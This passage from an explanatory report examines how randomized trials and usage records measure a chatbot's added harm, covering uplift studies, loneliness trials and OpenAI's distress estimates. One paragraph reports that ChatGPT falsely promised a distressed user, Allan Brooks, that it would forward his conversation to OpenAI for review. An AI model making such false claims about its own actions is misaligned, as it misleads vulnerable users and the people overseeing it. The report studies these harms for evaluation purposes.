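A larger trial tested medical advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever source they would normally use. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%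 and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. These people did no better than the control group on either measure.

The Oxford trial's control group is better suited to measuring marginal harm than an internet-only one, because participants chose their own substitutes. But the three models tested all date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for details that users leave out. Participants also judged written descriptions of somebody else's invented symptoms. A person with real chest pain knows more about it than a description contains, and is more frightened.

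### What can spoil the control group

If people in the control group use AI anyway, the trial will underestimate the effect. Suppose 20% of people succeed with a model and 10% without one. If a quarter of the control group secretly use a model and benefit as much as the treatment group, 12.5% of the control group succeed, and the measured ratio of success rates falls from 2 to 1.6. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this contamination among the main threats to such trials, along with companies updating a model halfway through.

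Active Site blocked language models on the laptops it supplied and on its network. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of a model on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argued that most people doing the written tasks had no reason to cheat, because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers.

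The same wage may also have made the model look more useful than it would be to a person who badly wants to know the answer. Searching usually takes more effort than asking a model, and someone with no stake in the result may give up. The researchers also can't hide who has the model, so people in the control group know that they have the poorer tool. At Active Site, control participants became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped them, while people who had the models came to think them less helpful.

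Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a version of Google's results page without AI summaries at the top. This gives a fair comparison with the web before language models. But someone who lost access to a chatbot today would still see the summaries, so the trial probably overstates what that person would lose.

Control groups also lose access to help from other people. Active Site let participants read forums such as Reddit but not post on them, and blocked email and messaging. These rules suit a study of someone working in secret. But most people with a rash or a legal problem can ask a relative or post a question, so a control group that can't do either may perform worse than people normally would. The trial would then overstate the model's usefulness, or understate its harm if the outcome is how often people are wrong.

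*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which five novices had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Three of the novices with o1 and one of those without it finished the task on the first attempt. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, and the team later judged that the task had been too easy for the control group to reveal much about the effect of o1. With only five people in each group, chance could also easily account for the difference.

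Dropouts can also bias a comparison. At Active Site, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, in almost equal numbers from the two groups. Among those who stayed, 80% of people with models and 63% of people without them grew cells successfully, a statistically significant difference. With everyone included, the rates were 69% and 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison that includes everyone is more reliable, because people who persevere with a model may differ from people who persevere without one.

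Finally, researchers have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. In RAND's hacking trial, the models refused at least one request from half the people using them. Active Site's models had no such filters. A trial without safeguards measures what could happen if someone bypassed them, but a released chatbot's marginal harm depends on the safeguards its users encounter.

### What a trial report should contain

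Readers can judge these problems only if the researchers describe them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for companies that report tests of whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons. The items include which version of the model the company tested, which safeguards were on, how people without the model performed, and which results would have changed the company's conclusion. The first version covers automated tests and offers only preliminary guidance on trials with people, but the items apply to both. Amazon's paper, for instance, gives its thresholds in detail but does not name the model.

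*Principles and Guidelines* gives 33 recommendations for trials, grouped under five principles. Four of the principles concern whether a trial measures the ability it is supposed to, whether the AI caused the difference, how far the result applies to other people and models, and whether the statistics support the conclusion. The fifth is openness about methods.

*Principles and Guidelines* calls for strong evidence before anyone announces a new effect, with a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, worry more about missing a real danger. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and they warn that strict corrections for testing many outcomes, such as the one Amazon used, can hide real risks.

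Both concerns are reasonable, and a strict threshold does little harm as long as nobody treats a failure to reach it as proof of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers name a worrying effect in advance and must then show that the true effect is smaller. Active Site's main result passes if the worrying effect is a fivefold increase, as in their example, but fails if it is a doubling, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62.

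### From added capability to added harm

These trials all measured what people could do or what they knew, not harm. Evaluators need several more numbers to estimate marginal harm from the results.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people, either experts or forecasters with good records, to judge how trial results relate to the risk of an outbreak. The typical respondent had expected 27% of Active Site's model group to finish the core tasks, about five times the real figure. The survey also asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people finished with models and 5% without. This fivefold difference little more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, their median estimate of the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage.

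A smaller rise makes sense because the definition includes laboratory accidents and attacks by people who already have the skills. The figures are still guesses. Before the respondents learned the trial's results, the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

For a simpler kind of misuse, the calculation can be set out in full. Let N be the number of people who would try to cause the harm, q the share of them who would use the chatbot, s_c the success rate with it and s_0 the success rate with their substitutes. If the chatbot does not affect who tries, then

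added successes = N × q × (s_c − s_0).

Multiplying by the average damage per success gives the marginal harm. A trial estimates only the two success rates. In every row of the table, 1,000 people a year would try without the chatbot, and the success rates are 25% with it and 5% without, a fivefold uplift.

| What happens outside the trial | Successes without the chatbot | Successes with it | Added successes |
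|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 use the chatbot | 50 | 250 | 200 |
| 100 use it | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 100 use it, and another 200 try only because it exists | 50 | 120 | 70 |
| 100 use it, and it talks 80 of them out of trying | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The last two rows fall outside the formula because the chatbot changes how many people try. Most trials can't detect this because researchers tell every participant to attempt the task. RAND found that models kept novices going, which is a hint that chatbots have this effect. Researchers could start by counting how many volunteers give up under each condition, though someone paid to attack a practice computer has different reasons to continue than someone with a grudge.

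Ordinary users also choose which questions to take to a chatbot, so its effect in ordinary use can be the opposite of its effect in a trial. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of easy questions wrong and 50% of hard ones, while people who search get 20% and 30% wrong. In a trial with equal numbers of each, there are 30 errors per 100 questions with the chatbot and 25 with search, so the chatbot appears to add five. If people use the chatbot only for easy questions and search for answers to the hard ones, the chatbot prevents ten errors per 100 questions they ask it.

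Users might equally do the reverse and bring the chatbot the questions that search has failed to answer. Researchers could test this by giving people both tools, recording which they choose for each question, and then randomly taking the chatbot away for some of the questions they chose to ask it. Even then, a wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. Counting errors also gives the same weight to mistakes of very different severity. A person who wrongly believes that a headache needs an ambulance wastes an evening, while one who wrongly believes that a stroke can wait until morning may die.

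## Trials that add or remove a chatbot in daily life

Loneliness and low mood develop over weeks, so researchers learn little about them from a task people finish in an afternoon. Researchers have to change how people use chatbots in daily life and observe the effects. In some trials, they decide what participants do instead of talking to a chatbot, while in others participants find their own substitutes, as users would have to if a chatbot disappeared.

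Most of these trials measure loneliness with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a set of questions about how often people feel left out, isolated or short of company.

### When researchers choose the substitute

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) compared a chatbot with three substitutes in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In April 2023, they randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with a friendly chatbot, texting a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The table gives average loneliness on a scale that runs to 100.

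| What people did for 15 minutes | Before | After | Change | Chatbot's change minus this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the chatbot | 34 | 27 | −7 | – |
| Texted a stranger | 38 | 31 | −7 | 0 |
| Watched YouTube | 32 | 29 | −3 | −4 |
| Did nothing | 41 | 46 | +5 | −12 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness much more than sitting alone did, but no more than talking to a stranger. De Freitas and colleagues also conclude that it worked better than YouTube, because loneliness fell significantly in the chatbot group and not in the YouTube group. But the fall in the YouTube group was just short of statistical significance, and a gap of 4 points between groups of 54 and 37 people could easily be due to chance.

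An evaluator could combine these results with diversion shares. If half of a chatbot's users would otherwise do nothing, 30% would watch YouTube and 20% would text a stranger, their loneliness would hardly change without the chatbot, so the chatbot lowers it by about 7 points. If 70% would text someone, 20% would watch YouTube and 10% would do nothing, the chatbot lowers loneliness by only 2 points. De Freitas and colleagues chose YouTube partly because, when they asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness, the most common answers were YouTube and social media. Nobody mentioned an AI companion, so their alternatives may differ from those of people who use one.

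In the team's next experiment, participants talked to a more advanced chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only recorded how lonely they felt. Loneliness averaged 37 before each conversation and 31 afterwards. However, it fell gradually over the week in both groups, and the gap between them did not widen. The chatbot users seem to have started each day's conversation about as lonely as the control group, which suggests that the relief was real but had worn off by the next day.

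A longer trial at the University of British Columbia also found that a chatbot gave no lasting relief from loneliness. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Students either chatted with Sam, a chatbot the team had built to act like an ideal supportive friend, texted a fellow first-year student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students who talked to Sam reported less negative mood afterward than those who wrote.

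A student who gives up a daily exchange with a classmate to talk to Sam therefore loses something, but few students have such an exchange. Li's team found the partners for this trial and asked each pair to write every day. Lila Metko adds in a summary that the partners met in person at the start, so each of these students gained an acquaintance on campus as well as someone to text. The trial is useful for a university choosing between a chatbot and a scheme for pairing up new students. It can't show whether Sam makes students lonelier than they would otherwise have been, and Li's team warn against reading it that way. They also think a chatbot might do more for people with fewer chances to meet anyone, such as some isolated elderly adults.

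*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Hardly anyone would choose word games as a substitute for company. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in the state of their relationships. People who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported that it had affected their relationships more. But the study did not randomize how human people thought Replika was, so this pattern may reflect differences in personality.

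Researchers at Dartmouth College compared Therabot, a chatbot they had built to provide therapy, with a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among people who got Therabot immediately than among those who had to wait. This is a reasonable comparison for someone who would otherwise get no treatment, but it may overstate the chatbot's benefit, because people who expect treatment in a few weeks have less reason to look for help elsewhere. The comparison doesn't apply to someone who would otherwise see a therapist.

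### Giving up AI for two weeks

The Facebook and Instagram experiment used a design that researchers call a deactivation trial. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same design with 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. They asked 306 participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

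Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group. The two-week group also reported meeting more people in person and feeling better supported. The difference in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew over the two weeks. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' emotional state, general wellbeing or working hours.

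An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and 20% of users are above some worrying level, lowering everyone's score by that amount would leave about 17% above it. The estimate is also imprecise. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) notes that the team had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.30 or more. Measuring each person several times made the estimate more precise than that threshold suggests, but the published figures still imply a plausible range of roughly 0.01 to 0.19.

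Giving up ChatGPT made participants less lonely, even though most had used it for practical tasks and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who can't ask an AI for a recipe or an idea for work ask a relative or a colleague instead, and benefit from the exchange. In written comments at the end, 7.7% of the two-week group's responses described turning to people in this way, and another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, and nearly as many reported an improvement.

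As in the Facebook experiment, the result already accounts for substitutes, so an evaluator can interpret it without diversion shares. But it doesn't show which substitute produced the benefit. If much of the benefit came from the few people who began asking colleagues for help, a user who works alone might gain nothing by giving up the chatbot.

### Asking people to talk to an AI

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report a trial of 12,365 French adults. They asked half to have at least one conversation a day about their personal lives with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual. People in the first group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, had more depressive feelings, and ate more dinners alone.

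*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the same people saw less of their friends and family but rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs. A company that judged its product by how much people enjoyed each conversation would have missed the harm. The effects may still be small, because the trial was large enough to detect very small ones. In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues expected about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

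The AI may not have caused all of the harm. The plan mentions the possibility that a daily conversation about personal matters encourages people to dwell on their problems, which a diary or a patient friend might also do. Because no group discussed the same subjects without the AI, the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of spending more time on one's worries. Participants who had to hold a daily conversation may also have had to look for problems to discuss, whereas an ordinary user who takes a quarrel to a chatbot is already thinking about it.

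Statisticians call this an encouragement design, because the researchers randomly choose whom to ask and leave those people free to ignore the request. Some people in the French trial will have skipped many of the conversations, and some in the control group already talked to an AI about their lives. The difference between the groups is therefore the effect of being asked, which Fréget and colleagues chose as their main measure. It is the right measure for a health service deciding whether to recommend chatbots to lonely patients, since patients can ignore recommendations too.

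Working out the effect of the conversations themselves takes another step. Suppose that researchers ask 1,000 people to talk to a chatbot every day and make no request of another 1,000. In the first group 500 people do so, and in the second 100 do so anyway. At the end, 320 people in the first group are often lonely, compared with 300 in the second. Being asked has raised the risk of loneliness by 2 percentage points. But the request led only 400 people to start talking to the chatbot. If it had no effect on anyone else, all 20 extra cases are among those 400:

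effect of use = difference in risk / difference in use = 2% / 40% = 5 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the request affects loneliness only by getting people to talk to the chatbot. The assumption would fail if a daily reminder from researchers studying loneliness made people feel lonelier. The instructions in the French trial's *Questionnaire* reduce this problem because the control group had to note each day whether they had discussed anything personal with an AI. Both groups were therefore reminded of the subject daily, although only one had to find something to discuss. The calculation also assumes that the request doesn't lead anyone to avoid the chatbot, which it might do for people who dislike being told what to do.

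Misreported chatbot use also distorts the estimated effect. If 200 of the 500 people in the first group falsely reported talking to the chatbot every day, the request changed the behaviour of 200 people rather than 400, and the effect of use is 10 points instead of 5. To protect participants' privacy, Fréget and colleagues never saw the conversations and relied on people's own counts of the days on which they had one.

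### Existing users and new ones

In the example, the 100 people who would have talked to the chatbot anyway do not affect the estimate, because people like them did so in both groups. But they are the chatbot's existing users, and marginal harm is about them. If using it lowers their risk of being often lonely by 10 percentage points, the chatbot currently prevents 10 cases among every 1,000 people, even though the trial correctly finds that it harms people who take it up on request. Existing users might benefit more because they chose the chatbot for a reason, such as having nobody else to talk to, or they might be worse off if they have come to depend on it.

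Deactivation trials study existing users, but stopping does not necessarily undo the effects of starting. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for three years may have let friendships lapse, and two weeks without it won't restore them. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but found no difference by daily minutes of use. This could be because AI gradually displaces human company. But people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways, and the researchers could not randomise when people joined.

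| Trial | Whose use the researchers changed | What they did without the AI | Loneliness with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | Online workers | Texted a stranger, watched YouTube or did nothing, as assigned | Much lower than after doing nothing, similar to texting a stranger |
| UBC Psychology | First-year students | Texted a fellow student or kept a journal, as assigned | Higher than with the student, similar to the journal |
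| Guingrich and Graziano | American adults recruited online | Played word games, as assigned | No clear difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | Regular ChatGPT users willing to stop for pay | Whatever they chose, except other AI assistants | Higher by 0.10 standard deviations |
| Fréget and colleagues | French adults who talked to an AI because researchers asked | Whatever they usually did | Higher |

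The results conflict less than they seem to. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation and told people not to socialise during the session. Over several weeks, a chatbot can also affect loneliness by changing how often its users see other people. A pleasant chat may leave someone less lonely soon afterwards but also less likely to ring a friend later that evening.

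The trials also differ in whether they test one product or AI in general. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 services, so ChatGPT users could not switch to Claude or Gemini. Their result is useful for decisions about AI assistants as a whole. Withdrawing ChatGPT alone would probably change loneliness much less than this block did, because most users could move to a rival. Withdrawing every assistant from everyone might change it more, since participants' friends and colleagues would also start asking one another for help.

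Fréget and colleagues let participants choose any AI tool, so their result applies to a mixture of products. The British Columbia trial tested one chatbot its researchers had built. A commercial companion app that messages its users to bring them back might affect loneliness differently.

### Who takes part, who drops out and what they report

To join the deactivation trial, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 1,250 met all their criteria. As in the Facebook experiment, the screening probably excluded some of the people who rely on the product most. If they would become much lonelier without it, the trial overstates the benefit of stopping for users in general. The French researchers asked participants how much they would want to be paid to give up AI for a week. Researchers running a deactivation trial could ask everyone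 they screen the same question, then offer that amount to a few of those who name a high price. That would show whether heavily attached users react differently, although it would be expensive.

Dropouts may also have biased the result. Zhao and colleagues gave their control group a day without AI partly so that similar shares of both groups would drop out. But 26% of the control group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71. If the additional dropouts in the control group had become half a standard deviation less lonely than the controls who stayed, including them would shrink the effect from 0.10 to about 0.03. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropouts and got similar estimates, but the adjustment could only account for differences that the surveys recorded.

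About 81% of those in the two-week group who finished had avoided AI throughout. If the others gained nothing, dividing by this share, as in the encouragement example, gives an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations for stopping completely. Most of the others probably gave up AI for at least some of the two weeks, so the effect should be between 0.10 and 0.12, assuming they would have benefited as much as everyone else from stopping completely.

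Self-reports are a more serious problem, because participants know they have stopped using ChatGPT, and many will have read that screens make people lonely. Someone who expects to feel better after a break may report feeling better, or may remember more of the conversations they had that week. Zhao and colleagues had the control group abstain for a day, hoping this would make the trial's purpose harder to guess. But a person who has gone without AI for two weeks knows which group they are in, or at least that they have given up a great deal.

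The follow-up survey gives some reason to doubt participants' self-reports. Two weeks after the break ended, people in the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group did. Yet ChatGPT's records, which 326 participants agreed to share, showed no significant difference in messages, sessions or time. The comparison isn't exact, because the records covered only one product and came from volunteers. Still, if people exaggerated how far they had cut down, they may also have exaggerated how much they socialised. Researchers could check reports of socialising by asking a friend or housemate of each participant, or by counting calls and messages on participants' phones with their consent. The French trial's count of dinners eaten alone is also a self-report, though a passing mood is less likely to affect it than a rating of loneliness.

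Withdrawal and novelty can bias a short trial in opposite directions. In the first few days, a regular user may be irritable and slow at work, which would make life without AI look worse than it would be after a month. The novelty of a break may also lead people to phone old friends for the first two weeks and then stop. Participants' social contact was still increasing when the two weeks ended, so neither bias can be ruled out.

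The difference in loneliness was larger two weeks after people could use AI again, at 0.16 standard deviations, than during the break. People may have formed new habits, such as asking a colleague before asking ChatGPT. But the records suggest they were using AI almost as much as before, so some of the improvement may have come from the satisfaction of having managed without it. People in the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives at the follow-up, but not at the end of the break. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered the follow-up survey, so uneven dropout may also have contributed.

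The encouragement trial has the opposite problem with habit, because four weeks may be too short for people to become good at using a chatbot. Some of the French participants were so unfamiliar with AI that the researchers offered them a video showing how to use one. Practising with a chatbot can also change what people would do without it. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) found that people asked to use AI for social and emotional purposes became more comfortable seeking personal help from it.

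### Why the results don't carry over to suicide or psychosis

None of these trials could have measured a chatbot's effect on suicide. The French trial followed 12,365 people for four weeks, or about 950 person-years. At a suicide rate of 15 per 100,000 people a year, we would expect 0.14 suicides in the whole trial. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 150,000 people in each group for a full year, and no ethics committee would allow researchers to let the deaths accumulate.

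The people at greatest risk are the least likely to take part. Researchers who test mental health products usually screen out anyone in immediate danger, because they can't responsibly leave them on a waiting list or assign them to an experimental chatbot. Trials of the general public may have no such rule, but people in the middle of a breakdown seldom sign up for a month of surveys. A trial can therefore find no serious harm simply because it included hardly anyone who was likely to suffer it.

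Lonely people are at higher risk of suicide, but average loneliness can be a misleading stand-in for that risk because a chatbot can affect the two in opposite ways. It might make thousands of people slightly lonelier by replacing small exchanges with colleagues, while lowering the risk for a few people in despair by persuading them to call a crisis line. Another chatbot might make most of its users less lonely but raise the risk for one of them by providing information about methods.

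Rare but severe harms also barely change an average. Suppose one user in 1,000 develops a severe delusion and that user's wellbeing falls by three standard deviations. The average for all users falls by 0.003 standard deviations, a twentieth of the smallest effect the French trial was designed to detect. The trial would probably record a handful of such cases at most, and those people might well stop answering surveys.

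These trials mostly tested brief or practical use, which may not carry the same risks as long conversations. Fréget and colleagues asked for one conversation a day, of any length, and most people in the deactivation trial used ChatGPT for practical tasks. The users whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied had reinforced their delusions over long exchanges with a chatbot. A brief daily chat may carry none of that risk, so a trial of brief chats reveals little about long ones. Comparing heavier and lighter users within a trial does not solve this problem when participants choose how much to use the chatbot. In the 28-day trial with 981 participants, people who used the chatbot more also tended to be lonelier, but the researchers had not assigned them to use it more, so this comparison cannot show that heavier use caused the loneliness.

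## What usage records can and cannot show

Trials are too small to detect changes in suicide or psychosis, but the largest chatbot companies hold records of hundreds of millions of users. These records include conversation logs, flags from automatic classifiers, and user surveys. They describe people who chose the chatbot for their own reasons, a condition that trials struggle to reproduce, but they include no baseline for comparison.

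The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so the shares can't be added together. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two shares amount to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

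These still appear to be OpenAI's latest estimates of distress among its users. The figures on teenagers that the company published in October 2026 measure how much they use ChatGPT rather than distress. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) gives the average in its title and adds that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch.

### Distress and added harm

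OpenAI's figures count users who seemed distressed, and a large user base will always include some. A man who starts planning suicide on Monday and tells ChatGPT on Tuesday is counted in the 0.15% whether the chatbot talks him out of it, makes him more determined or has no effect.

Most of the 1.2 million people OpenAI counts will also survive. If ChatGPT's weekly users die by suicide at 15 per 100,000 a year, the rate assumed earlier for the French trial, about 120,000 of them would die in a year, or 2,300 a week. Even if all 2,300 had told ChatGPT about their plans in their last week, more than 99% of the 1.2 million would have survived that week.

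The number of users flagged for distress can fall while harm rises. Suppose a company makes its chatbot answer every mention of despair with a curt message and a phone number, and half the people who used to confide in it stop doing so. The number of flagged users halves, although nobody is less distressed. If people trusted the chatbot more, more of them would be flagged.

OpenAI's figures on teenagers have a similar problem. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes, and OpenAI offered this as a sign that its measures work. But many chats end within any given five minutes without a reminder. If 40% of the chats with a reminder would have paused or ended in that time anyway, the reminder interrupted fewer than one in ten.

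Records are much better evidence of how a chatbot behaves. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a user who came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation to OpenAI for review. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent him. Establishing these facts doesn't require a baseline, because they concern what ChatGPT wrote rather than how it affected Brooks.

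OpenAI estimates that its 2025 update cut the rate of responses that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. This suggests that the chatbot behaved better by OpenAI's standards, but it doesn't show how many people were safer. The standards are also open to dispute, since the clinicians OpenAI had rate responses in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

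### Comparing users with everyone else

Comparing OpenAI's percentages with a national survey to judge whether ChatGPT users are more distressed than other people can be misleading. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a report in which 23.4% of American adults had a mental illness in the past year, far above OpenAI's 0.07% and 0.15%.

One reason is that the survey covers a year and OpenAI's figures cover a week. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people talk about suicidal plans every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if they are entirely different people each week. OpenAI has not published how often the same user appears in more than one week, which is needed to narrow this range.

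People also choose which weeks to open a chatbot. A survey that calls people on random days reaches them in good weeks as well as bad ones, but someone who opens ChatGPT only when desperate is distressed in every week that OpenAI counts them as a user.

The wording also differs, since "mental illness" includes mild anxiety, while OpenAI looked for signs of an emergency. Everyone who takes a survey is asked its question, but a log shows suicidal thoughts only if the user brings them up, so many distressed users may be missing from the 0.15%.

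Age differences also make usage records hard to compare with surveys. Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025) describes a nationally representative American survey in which use of chatbots for mental health advice was most common between the ages of 18 and 21. The survey's figure of one in eight is about 80 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers only young people and includes anyone who wanted advice, however minor the problem. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would need to know its users' ages, but its breakdown of ChatGPT use by age for September 2026 includes only users who had reported theirs.

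### When the classifier is wrong

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies rely on software classifiers to find the worrying ones. A classifier can miss people in distress and flag people who are fine, such as a novelist writing about a suicide. Its sensitivity is the share of distressed users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it does not flag.

Suppose that 0.1% of users are distressed, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million users, 1,000 are distressed and the classifier flags 800 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, or 999 people. In all it flags 1,799 users, or 0.18%, and only 44% of those flags are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags, despite the low error rate, because so few users are distressed.

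OpenAI describes this trade-off in a footnote and compares it to testing for a rare disease. The company warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures. It published neither the sensitivity nor the specificity behind the 0.15%, and did not explain whether it had corrected the estimate for false alarms. If the 0.15% is simply the share of users flagged, the true rate is

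true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The table applies this formula with a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | True rate if 0.15% are flagged | People among 800 million users | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.063% | 0.5 million | 33% |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 1.0 million | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.175% | 1.4 million | 93% |

A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in specificity nearly triples the estimate. A company would have to check tens of thousands of ordinary conversations by hand to measure specificity that precisely.

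False alarms also make changes look smaller. If the true rate in the million-user example halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, the share flagged falls only from 0.18% to 0.14%. An intervention that helped half the distressed users would appear to have helped fewer than a quarter.

Classifier errors can create an apparent link between use and distress. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless messages as a sign of distress. A user who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.01% chance of being flagged that week, and one who sends 500 has about a 0.5% chance. Heavy users would then appear 50 times as likely to be distressed, even if no user was.

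Missed cases are harder to study because nobody knows where to look for them. One method is to create accounts and stage conversations. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's. No alert reached the parent. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so most of the tests had probably ended too soon. According to 凤凰网, the testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced an alert. Parental alerts may use a stricter threshold than OpenAI's estimates of distress, so the tests do not show how many people the 0.15% leaves out.

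### People who were already unwell

Even a perfect classifier would probably find distress more often among some chatbots' users than among other people, because unhappy people have more reason to seek out those chatbots. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those with smaller social networks were more likely to use its chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who used them that way reported lower well-being.

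Chatbots may not be the cause of their users' low well-being. A recently widowed man might start talking to a companion app because he is lonely, and he would report low well-being with or without it. Comparing him with a non-user who has equally few friends would not solve the problem, because that person may not have lost a spouse.

Selection by illness can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. Someone with severe depression may not have the energy to type, and people who use a chatbot for work have to be well enough to hold a job. For a general assistant such as ChatGPT, it isn't obvious which kind of selection is stronger.

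### Illness that increases use

People's use also changes as they become ill. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep for only three hours a night and want to talk at four in the morning, when a chatbot is available and other people are asleep. Suppose 100 users are admitted to hospital with mania in a year, and the chatbot caused none of these episodes. In the week before admission, 60 of the 100 spend more than three hours a day with it, compared with 5% of users in an ordinary week. An analyst would find that such heavy use is 12 times as common just before an admission, and might conclude that heavy use brings on mania.

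The heavy use came before the admission, but the analyst would need to know whether it also came before the illness. Hospital records can't show this because they don't record early mania.

Illness and chatbot use may also reinforce each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that isolation and illness lead people to talk to chatbots more, and that an agreeable chatbot can then strengthen their false beliefs. The researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user, with varying levels of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This is some evidence that a chatbot can pick up a user's suspicions, but much weaker evidence about people, since the user was also a language model. If such a loop exists, the chatbot causes only part of the link between heavy use and illness,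 and a usage log can't separate that part from the rest.

A study in *Psychological Science*, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. It tried to separate the effect of chatbot use on loneliness from the effect of loneliness on chatbot use, and the results differed by measure of loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots became lonelier later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more did not become significantly less connected.

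The researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Both patterns could be real, but they could also come from something else in people's lives. For example, a failing marriage might lead a woman to start confiding in a chatbot in March and also make her feel isolated by September.

### Heavy users and light users

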